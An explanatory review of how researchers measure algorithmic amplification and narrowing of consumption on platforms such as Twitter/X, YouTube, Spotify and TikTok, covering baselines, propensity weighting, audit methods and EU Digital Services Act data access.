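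The most common baseline in research on Twitter and X is a chronological feed, which gives more space to people who post more. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models this by dividing a user's attention among followed accounts in proportion to how much each one posts. If someone follows only a pundit who posts nine times a day and a friend who posts once, 90% of the posts in their feed will be the pundit's, even if they care far more about the friend. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Arvind Narayanan adds that newest-first is itself an algorithm and that it also favours accounts that are already popular. Stray and colleagues note that a chronological feed has no defence against spam and can contain more borderline material than a ranked one.

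Chronological feeds also differ in what they include. On Facebook, someone building one would have to decide whether to include posts from groups the user has joined and posts that friends have commented on. Even on Twitter, a chronological feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. In the *Rabble-Rousers* audit, such accounts made up about 4,800 of the roughly 12,200 in participants' chronological feeds. They appeared because someone the participant did follow had retweeted them, possibly after finding the post in a ranked feed. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) compares a chronological baseline with one based only on who follows whom. Creators had much the same visibility under both, but the visibility of single posts varied more under the second. The choice between these two similar baselines could therefore change a researcher's conclusion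 about whether a platform had amplified a particular post.

Following an account is a more deliberate choice than clicking on a post, which is a good reason to use followed accounts as a baseline. But people can only follow accounts they have seen, and the platform may have recommended them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich use a simulation to show how much this could matter. They created 100 users with interests drawn from the same distribution and gave some of them, picked at random, an undeserved boost in the ranking. In each of 50 rounds, users saw the posts that ranked closest to their interests after the boost was applied, and had a 5% chance of following each account they saw. Over the next five rounds, Lum and Lazovich counted how often the boosted accounts appeared in ranked feeds and divided this by how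 often they would have appeared in chronological ones.

The ratio was about 1 however large the boost was, because the boosted accounts had gained so many extra followers during the first 50 rounds that chronological feeds were also full of their posts. When Lum and Lazovich gave nobody a boost during those rounds and introduced a large one only afterwards, the ratio was about 4. When they reduced an existing boost to a small one, the ratio fell below 1, so accounts that were still getting unfair help appeared to be discriminated against.

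The simulated users followed accounts at random, unlike real people, so the size of the error on a real platform is unknown. Its direction is more certain. If a ranking has long favoured some accounts and people have followed them as a result, a baseline built from follows will understate that favouritism. Lum and Lazovich suggest doing without a baseline for some purposes. They would count how many people saw overtly harmful material, and assess unfairness between groups by measuring how unequally the platform distributes exposure, while checking separately that readers are satisfied with what they see.

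Past clicks are closest to what the platforms mean by users' tastes, but they depend heavily on what the feed contained. Suppose the user's 40% share of political clicks came from a feed that was 30% political. Out of 1,000 posts, the user saw 300 political ones and clicked 40, and saw 700 others and clicked 60. If the feed had been only 20% political, like the accounts this user follows, the same tastes and click rates would have produced about 27 political clicks and 69 others, making politics 28% of clicks. The current feed's 30% is 0.75 times the 40% baseline but 1.07 times the 28% baseline, which is slight amplification.

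Asking people what they want avoids some of this, since they can ask for things they never click on. But *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* points out that they may be badly informed or have low expectations. They may also want something that isn't available. Someone who has only seen shouting matches about politics may ask for less politics, even though they would have liked more of it if it were calmer.

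On a platform where following matters little, researchers need another baseline. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses TikTok's early recommendations. The researchers had bots with scripted interests watch TikTok and measured the share of videos that matched each bot's interests before the feed had noticeably adapted. They used that share as one baseline and the average of these early shares across single-interest bots as another. The share of matching videos then rose quickly above both. This is a sensible way to measure how strongly TikTok responds to a viewer, but it can't detect a bias in what TikTok shows everyone from the start, because that bias is part of the baseline.

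### Comparing two rankings when neither is neutral

Defenders of amplification research can reply that a baseline doesn't have to be neutral to support a sound causal claim. If a user would see 30% politics with ranking and 20% in a chronological feed, then ranking causes a difference of ten percentage points. Similarly, a medical trial can show that a new drug lowers blood pressure more than an old one, even though the old drug isn't a neutral baseline.

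In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) defined amplification relative to a random 1% of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. Their ratio compares how likely a random user is to encounter a given set of posts on the algorithmic feed and on the chronological one. Stray and colleagues have doubts about the word "amplification", but would accept a statement that an item had a certain percentage "greater reach in system U than it would have had under system V".

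The reply is convincing, and it is the best reason to keep measuring amplification, but it also limits what the measurements can show. A difference between two feeds may have several causes. For example, X's For You feed both adds posts from strangers and sorts everything by predicted engagement. Suppose 20% of posts from followed accounts are political, and the share rises to 24% when strangers' posts are added and to 30% after sorting. The larger pool multiplies the share by 1.2 and sorting multiplies it by 1.25, for an overall ratio of 1.5. Someone who knew only the overall ratio might attribute the whole increase to the sorting.

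Switching one person to a different feed may also have a different effect from switching everybody. People with chronological feeds still see posts that others shared after finding them in ranked feeds. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make the chronological and ranked groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. Writers also adapt. If ranking favours angry posts and people learn to write more of them, chronological feeds become angrier too, which Milli and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their own comparison.

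Two studies of the same platform can also use "amplification" for different comparisons. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's For You feed with its chronological Following feed. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compares the For You feeds of left-leaning or right-leaning test accounts with those of politically balanced ones. If a commentator appeared 20 times per 1,000 posts in everybody's For You feed but would appear only five times in a chronological one, the first method would find amplification of 300%, while the second would find none because all the accounts saw the commentator equally often. Both results would be correct, since the first method measures what ranking adds and the second measures how much ranking differs with users' politics.

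### What the other three views compare feeds with

People who think recommenders reflect users' choices usually take recorded behaviour as the baseline. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared YouTube's recommendations with what real viewers had watched, and the Facebook researchers treated friendships as the users' own choice. In the table, defenders of recommenders would point to the clicks and the ratio of 0.75, while critics of engagement would point to what the user says they want and the ratio of 2. The two groups could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether a person's clicks or considered wishes should count for more, which no measurement of the feed can settle.

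People who worry about feedback loops need a baseline that isn't in the table, namely what a user would click on and whom they would follow if earlier recommendations had never favoured anything. Chaney and colleagues could calculate something similar because they had specified their simulated users' tastes. On a real platform, earlier recommendations have already affected what users click on and whom they follow, and perhaps also what they want. Researchers would have to estimate what people would have chosen from a different selection, because existing logs do not record that directly.

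## How users' tastes are separated from what they were shown

A platform's log records how people responded to the items they were shown, but not how they would have responded to the rest. A recommender shows people what it predicts they will like, and people mostly click on and rate things they like. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance that a response is in the log depends on what the response would have been. The missing responses would matter little if the recommender picked items at random, just as a pollster can learn about a country from a thousand randomly chosen people.

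*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with an imaginary film service. Half its users give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, and the other half do the opposite. Users mostly rate films they love, so the recorded ratings include very few one-star ratings. A program that predicted five stars from every user for every horror film and romance would look almost perfect when tested on the recorded ratings, even though its prediction for each film would be wrong by four stars for half the users.

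Logs that contain only likes are even harder to interpret because they also leave out rejections. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) collected about 46 million likes from a fan-fiction archive for *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*. The average story had 5,468 reads and 266 likes. The public data identify many of the people who liked a story but none of those who read it without leaving a like.

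### Counting a rare click for more

If researchers know how often the platform showed each item, they can correct for unequal exposure. In an invented example, a platform shows item A to 900 visitors and gets 540 clicks, and shows item B to 100 other visitors and gets 40. A has 93% of the clicks (540 of 580). But 60% of the visitors who saw A clicked on it, compared with 40% for B, so with equal exposure A would have had 60% of the clicks.

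The inverse-propensity correction reaches the same answer by weighting. A propensity is the probability that the log contains a particular user's response to a particular item, which here is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Each click then counts as 1 divided by its propensity:

A: 540 / 0.9 = 600  B: 40 / 0.1 = 400

These are the clicks each item would have received if all 1,000 visitors had seen it.

Dividing clicks by showings would have been simpler, but it works only if the visitors who saw B were typical. Suppose B is a documentary. Half the visitors are documentary fans, who have a 70% chance of clicking on it, and the other half have a 10% chance, so the average is 40%. A good recommender will show B mainly to the fans, so dividing clicks by showings will probably give a figure above 40%.

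| | Saw the documentary | Propensity | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 fans | 90 | 0.18 | 63 | 350 |
| 500 others | 10 | 0.02 | 1 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | – | 64 | 400 |

The simple click rate is now 64%, which overstates the documentary's general appeal. The weighted total is 400 clicks from 1,000 visitors, which gives the correct rate of 40%.

Weighting clicks this way makes the estimate noisier. The only click from outside the fans counts as 50, so the estimate would have been 45% if two of those ten people had happened to click, and 35% if none had. The noise is worst for items the recommender rarely shows to a group, which are often the items researchers most want to know about.

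The correction fails altogether when a propensity is zero. If the recommender had shown the documentary only to fans, there would be no responses from anyone else to weight. This is common because a feed that always shows the ten highest-scoring items gives every other item a propensity of zero for that user. The correction therefore requires some randomness in the selection, which Schnabel and colleagues assume throughout.

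The propensities also have to be roughly right. An advertising system that chooses its own ads can record the propensities, but on a film service where people pick what to watch, analysts must estimate them. An analyst who put the propensity of the non-fans at 0.04 instead of 0.02 would count their click as 25 instead of 50. Schnabel and colleagues show that overestimating the smallest propensities can be worthwhile if it reduces noise more than it adds bias. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) proposes checking the estimates against the log. Among user-item pairs with an estimated propensity of 10%, for instance, about one in ten should appear there.

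Even a perfect correction for what users were shown measures only their current tastes. If being shown comedy for a year has made someone fonder of it, their higher click rate still counts as taste.

### Songs and coats picked at random

Schnabel and colleagues first tested the correction where they knew the right answer. They filled in the gaps in a table of film ratings by 944 people, treated the result as the truth, and then revealed about 5% of it, with high ratings much more likely to appear than low ones. They used this sample to judge several sets of deliberately flawed predictions, including these two:

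| Flaw in the predictions | True average error (stars) | Error estimated without correction | Error estimated with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some one-star ratings predicted as five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| As many four-star ratings predicted as five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The first set of predictions has four times the error of the second, but without the correction it appears far more accurate, because the sample is missing most of the one-star ratings it gets wrong.

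With real people there is no complete table to check against, so the researchers used data that included ratings of random items. In a Yahoo dataset, 15,400 people rated songs of their own choosing, and 5,400 of them also rated ten songs picked at random. For a second dataset, the researchers paid 290 online workers to look for a coat in a simulated shop with 300 coats. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. For each dataset, the researchers trained their software on the self-selected ratings and tested it on the random ones.

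The correction cut the average error from 1.15 stars to 0.81 for songs, but only from 0.92 to 0.86 for coats. One possible reason is that the researchers used a small part of the random ratings to estimate the propensities for songs, while for coats they relied on facts such as the worker's age and the coat's colour. Correcting a log without any random data may therefore reduce the error only modestly.

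Random data have a weakness, because rating a song on request differs from what people do in a feed. A platform could avoid this by putting random items into real feeds, but users would then see many items they don't want. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) illustrates the trade-off with two film viewers whose tastes differ. A recommender that learns from responses to its own suggestions comes to treat their tastes as the same, while one that recommends at random does not. The paper proposes modelling how recommendations affect ratings, so that the system can correct for its influence without showing people random films.

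### Taking the recommender out of old ratings

Many older datasets contain ratings but no record of what each user was shown. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to remove the recommender's influence using the ratings alone. They treat the ratings as a mixture of those people would have given anyway and those that followed a recommendation. Any single rating could be of either kind, so the method needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the recommender suggests items similar to those a user has already rated highly, that users accept its suggestions at a steady rate, and that its influence stays smaller than that of their own tastes.

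Under these assumptions, each round of recommendations adds a fainter copy of the patterns already in the ratings, such as the tendency of people who like one space film to like others. The copies add up to

observed strength = true strength / (1 − α × true strength²)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the feedback. If α is 1, a weak pattern of strength 0.1 barely changes, one of 0.5 grows to 0.67, and one of 0.8 grows to 2.2. Solving the equation in reverse shrinks the strong patterns back to size. The researchers then compared the original and corrected tables and estimated the share of ratings that feedback had affected.

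| Ratings | Share apparently affected |
|---|---|
| Jokes on Jester, which the researchers treated as free of feedback | 4–5% |
| Salganik and colleagues' songs, weak social influence | 11% |
| The same songs, strong social influence | 15% |
| Netflix films | 27% |
| MovieLens films, three releases of increasing size | 28%, 30% and 38% |

The songs scored higher under strong social influence than under weak influence, as expected, but nobody knows the true figure for Netflix or MovieLens. Sinha and colleagues suggest that Netflix scored lower than MovieLens because its recommendations matched people's tastes better, but Netflix users could just as well have followed the recommendations less often.

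Beer and wine ratings scored between 15% and 22%, compared with 12% for fine foods. This surprised the researchers, who guessed that drinkers agree about features such as the age of a wine. If so, the method mistook shared taste for the influence of a recommender. The researchers call their table of true ratings "a convenient fiction", and the method is safer for comparing datasets than for finding out what any person would have liked.

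### What each kind of audit can identify

People outside a platform rarely have access to its logs, so they have to collect their own data. How well they can separate users' tastes from what users were shown depends on how they collect it.

| Design | What it can identify | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Platform experiment | The effect of one feed instead of another on real users | Anything the company chooses not to test or publish |
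| Sock puppets | How a feed responds to behaviour the auditor controls | What people would choose from it |
| Donated data | What volunteers did, sometimes over years | What they saw and ignored, if the company's records leave it out |
| Browser extension | What appeared on volunteers' screens and how they responded | How they would have responded to a different selection |
| Source code, or a reconstruction of the ranking | What a change in the rules does to the order of posts | What the real system predicts for a particular person |

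Platform experiments are the best of these methods at establishing cause, because the company assigns feeds at random. Twitter's experiment, which Huszár and colleagues analysed, covered nearly two million people. Donated data and data from extensions come only from people willing to share them. Influences other than the feed also affect real users, which *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) gives as a weakness of audits that recruit them. But extensions show how often posts appeared on users' screens, which public data do not. One, Horus, recorded 16.7 million appearances of tweets on the screens of 739 active Twitter users, who gave them 91,129 likes.

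Published code may show that a reply counts for more than a like, but the predicted chance of a reply comes from a model that the company trained on private data.

Sock puppets let an auditor change one thing at a time. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* separates an account's attributes from its behaviour so that researchers can test the effect of a single attribute. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) add in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that puppets don't need the platform's cooperation. However, most platforms forbid them, and some recommenders may be able to detect them and treat them differently.

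Findings from puppets can also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments on what personalises a TikTok feed, which took about nine person-months, and found that the results had changed significantly in three years. Watching a video now had the strongest effect, which grew if the puppet watched for longer or more than once. When the researchers later examined the data TikTok held on the puppets' accounts, they found signs that the recommender may have ignored likes and follows in some tests. An auditor who didn't check this data might conclude that likes have little effect on real users' feeds too.

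### The amplification paradox

In several audits, bots that followed YouTube's recommendations reached increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. But browsing records show that people seldom reach extreme videos this way. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) built a small simulation in which both findings are true.

The setup has 600 users, arranged from far left to far right, and 600 videos on five topics, with 75 videos at each extreme. The extreme videos appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender uses collaborative filtering, offering each user 20 videos at a time based on what the ten most similar users have watched. The researchers first let everyone choose according to taste until the system had a full log. Then they reset one user's history at a time to a single video and observed what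 happened next.

In the first test, users picked at random from whatever the system offered, as many audit bots do. Wherever they started, extreme videos made up a growing part of their recommendations. For users who started with one far-right video, far-right videos rose from about 13% of recommendations, close to their share of the catalogue, to about 17% after 20 steps.

In the second test, users chose according to taste. Those who started in the centre were rarely offered extreme videos and rarely picked them. The researchers also calculated what each user would have chosen from the whole catalogue without a recommender. With the recommender, no group watched more extreme material than this baseline, and users on average watched less. A bot that followed the recommendations blindly, however, would have found a growing number of extreme videos.

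The mechanism depends only on how few people a topic appeals to, not on its politics. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that videos about Japanese carpentry might behave the same way. They also suggest that people who want more niche videos than the recommender shows them will turn to subscriptions and outside links. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues found many viewers of extreme channels doing this.

The researchers compare their model to an "existence proof". It shows that the two sets of findings can both be right, but they didn't try other settings, and YouTube may work differently. The simulated tastes also never change, so the model can't be used to test whether someone who kept seeing extreme videos would come to want them.

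The counterfactual bots on YouTube also followed recommendations blindly, but they ended up watching more moderate videos than the viewers whose histories they had copied. The two results are compatible because a feed can be more extreme than the catalogue and still less extreme than what a committed viewer picks.

### One simulated Twitter, several verdicts

In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) studied how much an auditor's own choices affect the result. They used the Horus data to train models that predict likes and retweets, then built two feeds for each of 6,363 real French Twitter accounts over 15 days. One feed was ranked by predicted engagement and the other showed the newest tweets first. This let them audit the same feeds in different ways.

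The size of the measured effects depended on how the sock puppets were set up. In one earlier audit of Twitter, puppets followed fewer than 60 accounts, but three quarters of Twitter's users follow more than 150. In the simulation, accounts that followed between 10 and 100 others saw tweets with a median age of 4.8 hours in the ranked feed and 2.8 hours in the chronological one. With realistic numbers of followed accounts, the gap widened to 4.5 hours versus 47 minutes. Session length also mattered. An auditor who collected only the top ten tweets would find 40% less variety of authors in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, compared with 30% less at realistic session lengths.

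The political leaning of the puppet accounts could reverse an audit's finding. Across all users, ranking helped politicians of the right more than those of the left, and tweets by far-right members of parliament appeared 70% more often in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. Within each political group of users, however, ranking mostly favoured politicians close to the users' own views. Far-left users saw 42% more tweets from Communist members and 31% fewer from President Macron's centrist party. An auditor whose puppets resembled these users would report that ranking makes the centre less visible, while an auditor with centrist puppets would report the opposite. The exception was that far-left users also saw more of some far-right politicians, who were similarly hostile to elites.

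The measure of exposure could also affect the result. Huszár and colleagues measured reach, the number of users who saw at least one of a group's tweets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also counted impressions, the total number of times the tweets appeared. For far-left users and the far-left party LFI, ranking lowered reach by 10% but raised impressions by 34%. For example, if 50 people each see two of the party's tweets in the chronological feed and 45 people each see three in the ranked feed, reach falls by 10% but impressions rise from 100 to 135.

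The simulated ranking was much simpler than Twitter's. It ignored replies, left out posts from strangers and had no feedback loop. It amplified politicians by between 12% and 108% across all users, whereas Twitter's own researchers consistently measured more than 100%. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the real Twitter, but they show that two competent auditors could study the same feeds and disagree about which side the ranking helps.

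### What researchers can now ask for

According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, independent researchers used to have to choose between collaborating closely with a platform and working in a legal grey zone, where they risked retaliation. Access then got worse. Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

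The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. There are now about 25 of these, according to conference notes by the media researcher Axel Bruns (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers who meet certain criteria can apply directly to a platform for publicly accessible data, such as a library of public posts. Those who pass an official vetting can request data that the public can't see.

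The second route opened on 29 October 2025, and Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reports that it covers information about how recommendations and algorithms work. This could be much more useful for separating taste from exposure. A log of everything the platform showed, with the probability of showing each item, would let outsiders apply the inverse-propensity correction. Such a log would not help with items that had no chance of being shown.

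Both routes are only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, says these include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors and people's well-being. A study of political skew should fit under one of these headings, but a study of popularity bias among songs might be harder to fit.

The main dispute in 2026 has been with X. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for failures over researchers' access to public data (Bekavac and Palmieri, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, 2026). The Commission found that X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications badly and limited how much data people could collect. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee called the decision a "secret censorship ruling", although the law required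 its publication (Digital Watch, *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*).

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this. X promised eligible researchers free access and faster screening, and said its terms would no longer forbid them to collect public data automatically from its pages (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Board for Digital Services, which the Commission consulted, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit its own compliance. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. It is still unclear whether a researcher turned away by a platform could sue it for breaching the Act. Peers writes that EU case law has not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act or only the authorities can.

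## Whether people's consumption narrows over time

In the comedy example, a feedback loop raised comedy's share of a feed from half to 98% in ten rounds. Real services have retrained their recommenders many more times. If their loops behaved the same way, long-time users should watch, hear and buy an ever narrower range of things. Researchers have looked for this narrowing in film ratings, shop purchases, music, podcasts and TikTok videos, but their results differ, partly because they measured different kinds of variety.

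### One person's variety and everyone's

Individual diversity is the variety in what one person consumes, and aggregate diversity is the variety in what a whole population consumes. One can rise while the other falls. For example, if four people each listen to a different genre, and then all switch to the jazz and folk that a music service recommends, each person goes from one genre to two while the group goes from four to two.

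| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Genres played by the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Jazz | Folk | Metal | Opera | 4 |
| After | Jazz, folk | Jazz, folk | Jazz, folk | Jazz, folk | 2 |

Suppose each listener in a group plays one genre, and the group plays four in total. If a recommender leads them all to play the same two genres, each listener plays more genres than before, but the group plays fewer. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette et al., 2020) uses a similar example to explain how recommenders could broaden each person's consumption while concentrating total sales, as many economic studies have argued.

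Now suppose the service starts to personalise, and Ana and Ben end up playing only jazz while Chloe and Dev play only folk. Each person's listening has narrowed to one genre. The group still divides its listening equally between jazz and folk, so aggregate diversity measured by that split hasn't changed. But the listeners have become less alike, which some researchers count as a rise in aggregate diversity.

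### Film ratings at MovieLens

MovieLens is a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), by Tien Nguyen and colleagues, used its records to test whether people who follow recommendations end up watching a narrower range of films. The data covered 217,267 users and about 20 million ratings, according to *Recommendation algorithms*, a summary by the consultancy IntoTheMinds.

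The researchers divided each person's history into blocks of ten consecutive ratings. They left out the first 15 ratings because MovieLens suggests those films to learn a new user's tastes. They also left out ratings from the next three months, when people may be rating films they saw before joining. They used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in a block were, so the measure reflects what the films are like and not just who watched them. They compared people who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who had never taken any.

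Both groups' consumption narrowed over time, but less so among people who followed recommendations. The films MovieLens recommended also became more alike as people rated more films. In the research group's account of the study, Nguyen (2014) concludes that narrowing is "just the natural state of developing preferences" and that a recommender can slow it down. As a possible explanation, he told Communications of the ACM that people avoid the risk of wasting two or three hours on an unfamiliar film unless a system they trust predicts that they will like it.

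*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) built this idea into a simulation. A viewer who enjoys one space film learns something about other space films but nothing about musicals, so without recommendations a cautious viewer keeps choosing space films. In the simulation, recommendations reduced this narrowing but made users' choices more alike, as in the table of four listeners.

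The MovieLens result casts doubt on the assumption that recommenders must be the cause of narrowing, but it is weaker evidence that recommendations broaden people's viewing, because users chose whether to follow them. People who take suggestions may be more adventurous to begin with. Those who ignored MovieLens may also have taken suggestions from Netflix or a video shop, and the study covered only the films they rated. According to IntoTheMinds, the differences were small.

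### What shoppers bought

A randomised experiment avoids this self-selection. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2019), Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar analysed one involving about 1.1 million users of a large North American retailer's website. Some saw recommendations based on what other customers had viewed or bought, and others saw none. According to Holtz and colleagues' summary, the recommendations either increased or did not affect the variety each person bought, but they reduced aggregate diversity.

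In Lee and Hosanagar's data, sales of niche products rose, but sales of popular products rose more. For example, if niche products went from 10 sales to 12 while popular ones went from 90 to 130, the niche share would fall from 10% to 8.5%. The recommender helped shoppers find products that were new to them, but it tended to lead different shoppers to the same products.

This is popularity bias without a narrowing of what each person consumes. It is consistent with the simulations in which a shared feedback loop concentrates consumption on fewer items, but it is evidence against the idea that every recommender confines people to what they already buy.

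### A hundred million Spotify listeners

Music services are a better place to look for gradual narrowing, since people use them for hours a day over many years. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied more than 100 million listeners, who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. The researchers, most of whom worked at Spotify, separated music people found through searches, their own collections or other users' playlists from music Spotify selected.

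To compare the two, the researchers used Spotify's description of each song as a set of 40 numbers. Software derives these from more than 850 million playlists, so songs that often share a playlist get similar numbers. The researchers averaged the numbers of all the songs a person had played and measured how close a typical song was to that average. Someone who plays only Beatles songs scores high and counts as a specialist, while someone who mixes funk with Gregorian chant scores low and counts as a generalist.

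The vast majority of listeners chose more varied music for themselves than Spotify chose for them. Listeners whose music became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 tended to play more from their own libraries and less from Spotify's selections.

The researchers stress that both findings are associations. People may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search when they want something different, in which case the narrower selections are what they wanted. A listener who becomes curious about new music may also start searching more, so curiosity could explain both changes. The category of music selected by Spotify also included charts and its editors' playlists, so not all of it was personalised.

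The study also tracked how much the variety of each person's listening changed. Variety scores from July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with scores from the following month and 0.56 with scores from a year later. Anderson and colleagues take this as a sign that variety is a fairly stable trait, which would be hard to reconcile with a feedback loop that quickly turns generalists into specialists. But the comparison used each person's rank among listeners who played a similar amount of music. Ranks would stay the same if everyone's listening narrowed equally, so the correlations can't rule out a general decline in variety.

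Spotify has a commercial reason to avoid such a decline. At the same level of activity, generalists were up to 25 percentage points less likely than specialists to leave the service and up to 35 points more likely to move from the free version to a paid one. The researchers could not tell whether varied listening kept people on Spotify or whether keen music lovers were more likely both to listen widely and to stay.

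The picture is more favourable when the baseline is people's listening before they joined Spotify. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people listened to a larger set of music after joining, which by itself makes their listening overlap more. Two people who each pick 10 of the same 100 albums at random will on average share one, or a tenth of their choices, but if each picks 50 they will share 25, or half. After adjusting for this, the study found that people's listening became less alike, and more so over time and among heavy users. Joining Spotify therefore seems to broaden what people hear, even though Spotify's own selections are narrower than what the same people find for themselves. However, the effect of joining also includes the effect of having millions of songs to search, which is separate from recommendations.

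### The podcast experiment

Holtz and colleagues, a team from MIT and Spotify, analyzed an experiment that ran for two weeks in April and May 2019. Spotify put a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen of 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. One group saw podcasts that a neural network had chosen for each person, based mainly on their music history. The other saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

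The researchers measured individual diversity with Shannon entropy, using 13 podcast categories such as comedy, true crime and sport:

entropy = −Σ (share of category × natural logarithm of share)

A person who listens only to comedy scores 0, and one who splits their listening equally between comedy and sport scores 0.69. Aggregate diversity measures how far each listener's mix of categories is from the average mix.

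| Outcome | Personalised compared with popular suggestions |
|---|---|
| Podcasts played per user | +28.9% |
| People who played at least one | +36.3% |
| Individual diversity among people who played at least one | −11.5% |
| Individual diversity among all users | +21.2% |
| Difference between listeners | +6.0% |

The third and fourth rows show opposite effects because they average over different groups of users. Anyone who played no podcasts has an entropy of 0, so the average for all users rose when personalised suggestions led more people to start listening. But those who did listen had a narrower mix.

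Holtz and colleagues explain that the 11.5% is not a clean causal estimate because the two sets of listeners were different kinds of people. Some of those in the personalised group would not have played anything if they had seen the popular list. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either case, using age, gender and account age to identify who they probably were. Their entropy fell by 0.07, so differences in who listened don't seem to fully explain the narrowing.

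Part of the difference could still come from how the measure works. The researchers divided each play equally between a podcast's category labels, so someone who played a single podcast scored 0.69 if it had two labels and 0 if it had one. Most users in the experiment played nothing, and many of the rest can't have played much in two weeks. If the neural network favoured podcasts with fewer labels, listeners would score lower even if their interests were no narrower. The researchers could not determine how much of the difference this explains.

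Total listening was also less concentrated. Among the 1,000 most played podcasts, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every podcast gets an equal share and close to 1 when one gets nearly everything, fell from 0.69 to 0.64. Individual variety therefore fell while aggregate variety rose, and Lee and Hosanagar found the opposite of both for shopping.

The two experiments are compatible because they made different comparisons. Lee and Hosanagar's baseline was a shop with no recommendations. Holtz and colleagues' was a list of popular podcasts, so almost any personalised selection would have spread listening over more podcasts. The studies also differed in what they counted (products or categories) and in the algorithms they tested. An experiment on an online news site by Jörg Claussen and colleagues, summarised by Holtz and colleagues, agrees with the podcast result. Personalisation reduced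 the variety each reader consumed, even in parts of the site that the company had not personalised.

### How steady is a TikTok feed?

None of these services resembles TikTok, where a person can watch hundreds of short videos in an evening and the software picks nearly all of them. Critics worry most about the "rabbit hole", a long run of increasingly similar or extreme videos.

Whether recommendations shift toward extreme material depends on the platform. Joe Whittaker and colleagues (2021), in *Recommender Systems and the Amplification of Extremist Content*, had test accounts interact with far-right material on YouTube, Reddit and Gab, a social network with many far-right users. YouTube then gave extreme material more prominence, but Reddit and Gab did not. Because the experiment didn't observe real users, it could not show how many people interact with far-right material as the test accounts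 did.

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the records of 347 real TikTok users. European data protection law lets users demand a copy of their data, and these users had donated theirs to researchers. The records included 9.2 million video views. The analysis covered the first 1,000 videos watched by each of the 220 users who had watched at least that many.

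The researchers sorted these videos into two kinds. A video "exploits" a known interest if it is connected to something the user did earlier, for instance if it shares a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos and the user liked that earlier video or watched it to the end. Any other video "explores", meaning TikTok is apparently testing whether the user might like something different. Some matches arise by chance, since many unrelated videos share hashtags. To find out how many, the researchers shuffled videos between users and ran five bots that behaved at random.

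| Feed | Videos classed as exploiting an interest |
|---|---|
| Real users | A little over 50% |
| Bots behaving at random | 31% |
| Shuffled feeds | 20% |

After allowing for chance matches, Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that TikTok exploited users' interests in 30% to 50% of the videos. This share rose at first but was roughly constant after about 100 videos, whereas a runaway loop would have kept pushing it up. The result looks more like the version of the comedy example in which the platform reserves part of the feed for exploration and the mix of videos stabilises, though TikTok appears to explore far more than the 10% in that example.

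The finding is limited evidence against narrowing. It covers each donor's first 1,000 videos, but donors had watched about 26,500 on average. The measure also counts a match with any recent interest, so it can miss a loss of variety. If a user with ten interests gradually lost nine, the share of matching videos could stay at 50% while the feed narrowed to a single subject.

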